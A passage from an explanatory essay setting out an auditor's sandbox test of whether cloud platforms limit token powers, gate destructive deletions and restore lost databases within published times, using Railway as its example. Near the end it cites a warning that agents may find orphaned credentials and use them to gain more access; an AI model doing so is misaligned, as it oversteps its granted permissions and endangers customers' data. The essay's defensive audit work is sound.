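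Railway has already accepted much of this in principle. Abdelwahab wrote that destructive actions should have undo paths and that tokens "should have scopes that match the task", though he presented these as product goals, not duties.

### A conformance test in a sandbox account

An auditor could test the clauses on any platform without the platform's cooperation. The auditor should use an ordinary account on a cheap plan, because enterprise plans often include protections that small customers don't get.

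1. **Prepare the data.** The auditor creates a database on a new volume, without marking it as temporary. A small program adds a numbered row every minute. The auditor then waits for the platform to take its usual backup.
2. **Create a token by the default route.** The auditor accepts every preselected option and notes what the page says about the token's powers. They then try each operation on disposable resources and list what works. They check the resources themselves, since some APIs return a success code with a refusal. They repeat this step with the command-line login and the MCP connection.
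3. **Request the deletion.** The auditor creates a token that is allowed to delete the marked volume and uses it to send the request through the API. Separate copies of the volume are used to test wiping and any other route to the same result.
4. **Record what intervenes.** The platform may refuse the request, hold it, delay it or carry it out at once. The auditor uses the same token to try to approve the request, shorten the delay, and delete the backups. With the approval setting on, they also approve one destructive request and then change its target, which should require a new approval.
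5. **Restore the data.** The auditor reports the loss through the normal support channel or uses the published procedure, then measures the missing rows and the time taken. A separate test restores a backup after a table has been dropped.
6. **Run the nightly pipeline.** A script creates and deletes 50 temporary databases with nobody available to approve anything. Without this step, a platform could pass by blocking every deletion.

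Suppose the auditor drops the table at 14:00 and reports it at 14:10. The restored database is ready at 19:40, and its newest row dates from 13:20. The customer has lost 40 minutes of data and waited five and a half hours after the report. A platform that had published limits of 24 hours for data loss and four hours for restoration would meet the data-loss limit but exceed the restoration limit.

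One successful restoration isn't strong evidence that a platform reliably meets its published recovery time. A platform that met that time in only nine cases out of ten would still pass three tests in a row 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). It would take 29 consecutive passes to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Auditors would therefore need to automate the test and run it throughout the year, including at weekends.

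Railway would have failed this rule in April 2026. Judging by its later documentation, it would now meet its own published 48-hour recovery window for a deleted volume, but not the seven days in the model clause. Its default token and its handling of volume wipes would still fail.

The test can't check everything. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, but the test wouldn't detect this risk because a new account contains no forgotten tokens. Restoring a small test database reveals little about restoring a very large one, or about restoring thousands of databases after a platform-wide failure. The auditor also can't see whether the backups share a disk or an administrator's credential with the original, so checking that requires inspecting the platform's own systems.

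The test also doesn't show whether a tired developer would read an approval request as carefully as the auditor did. Even on a platform that had passed every step, commands sent directly to a database, as in both Prisma cases, would cause the same damage.
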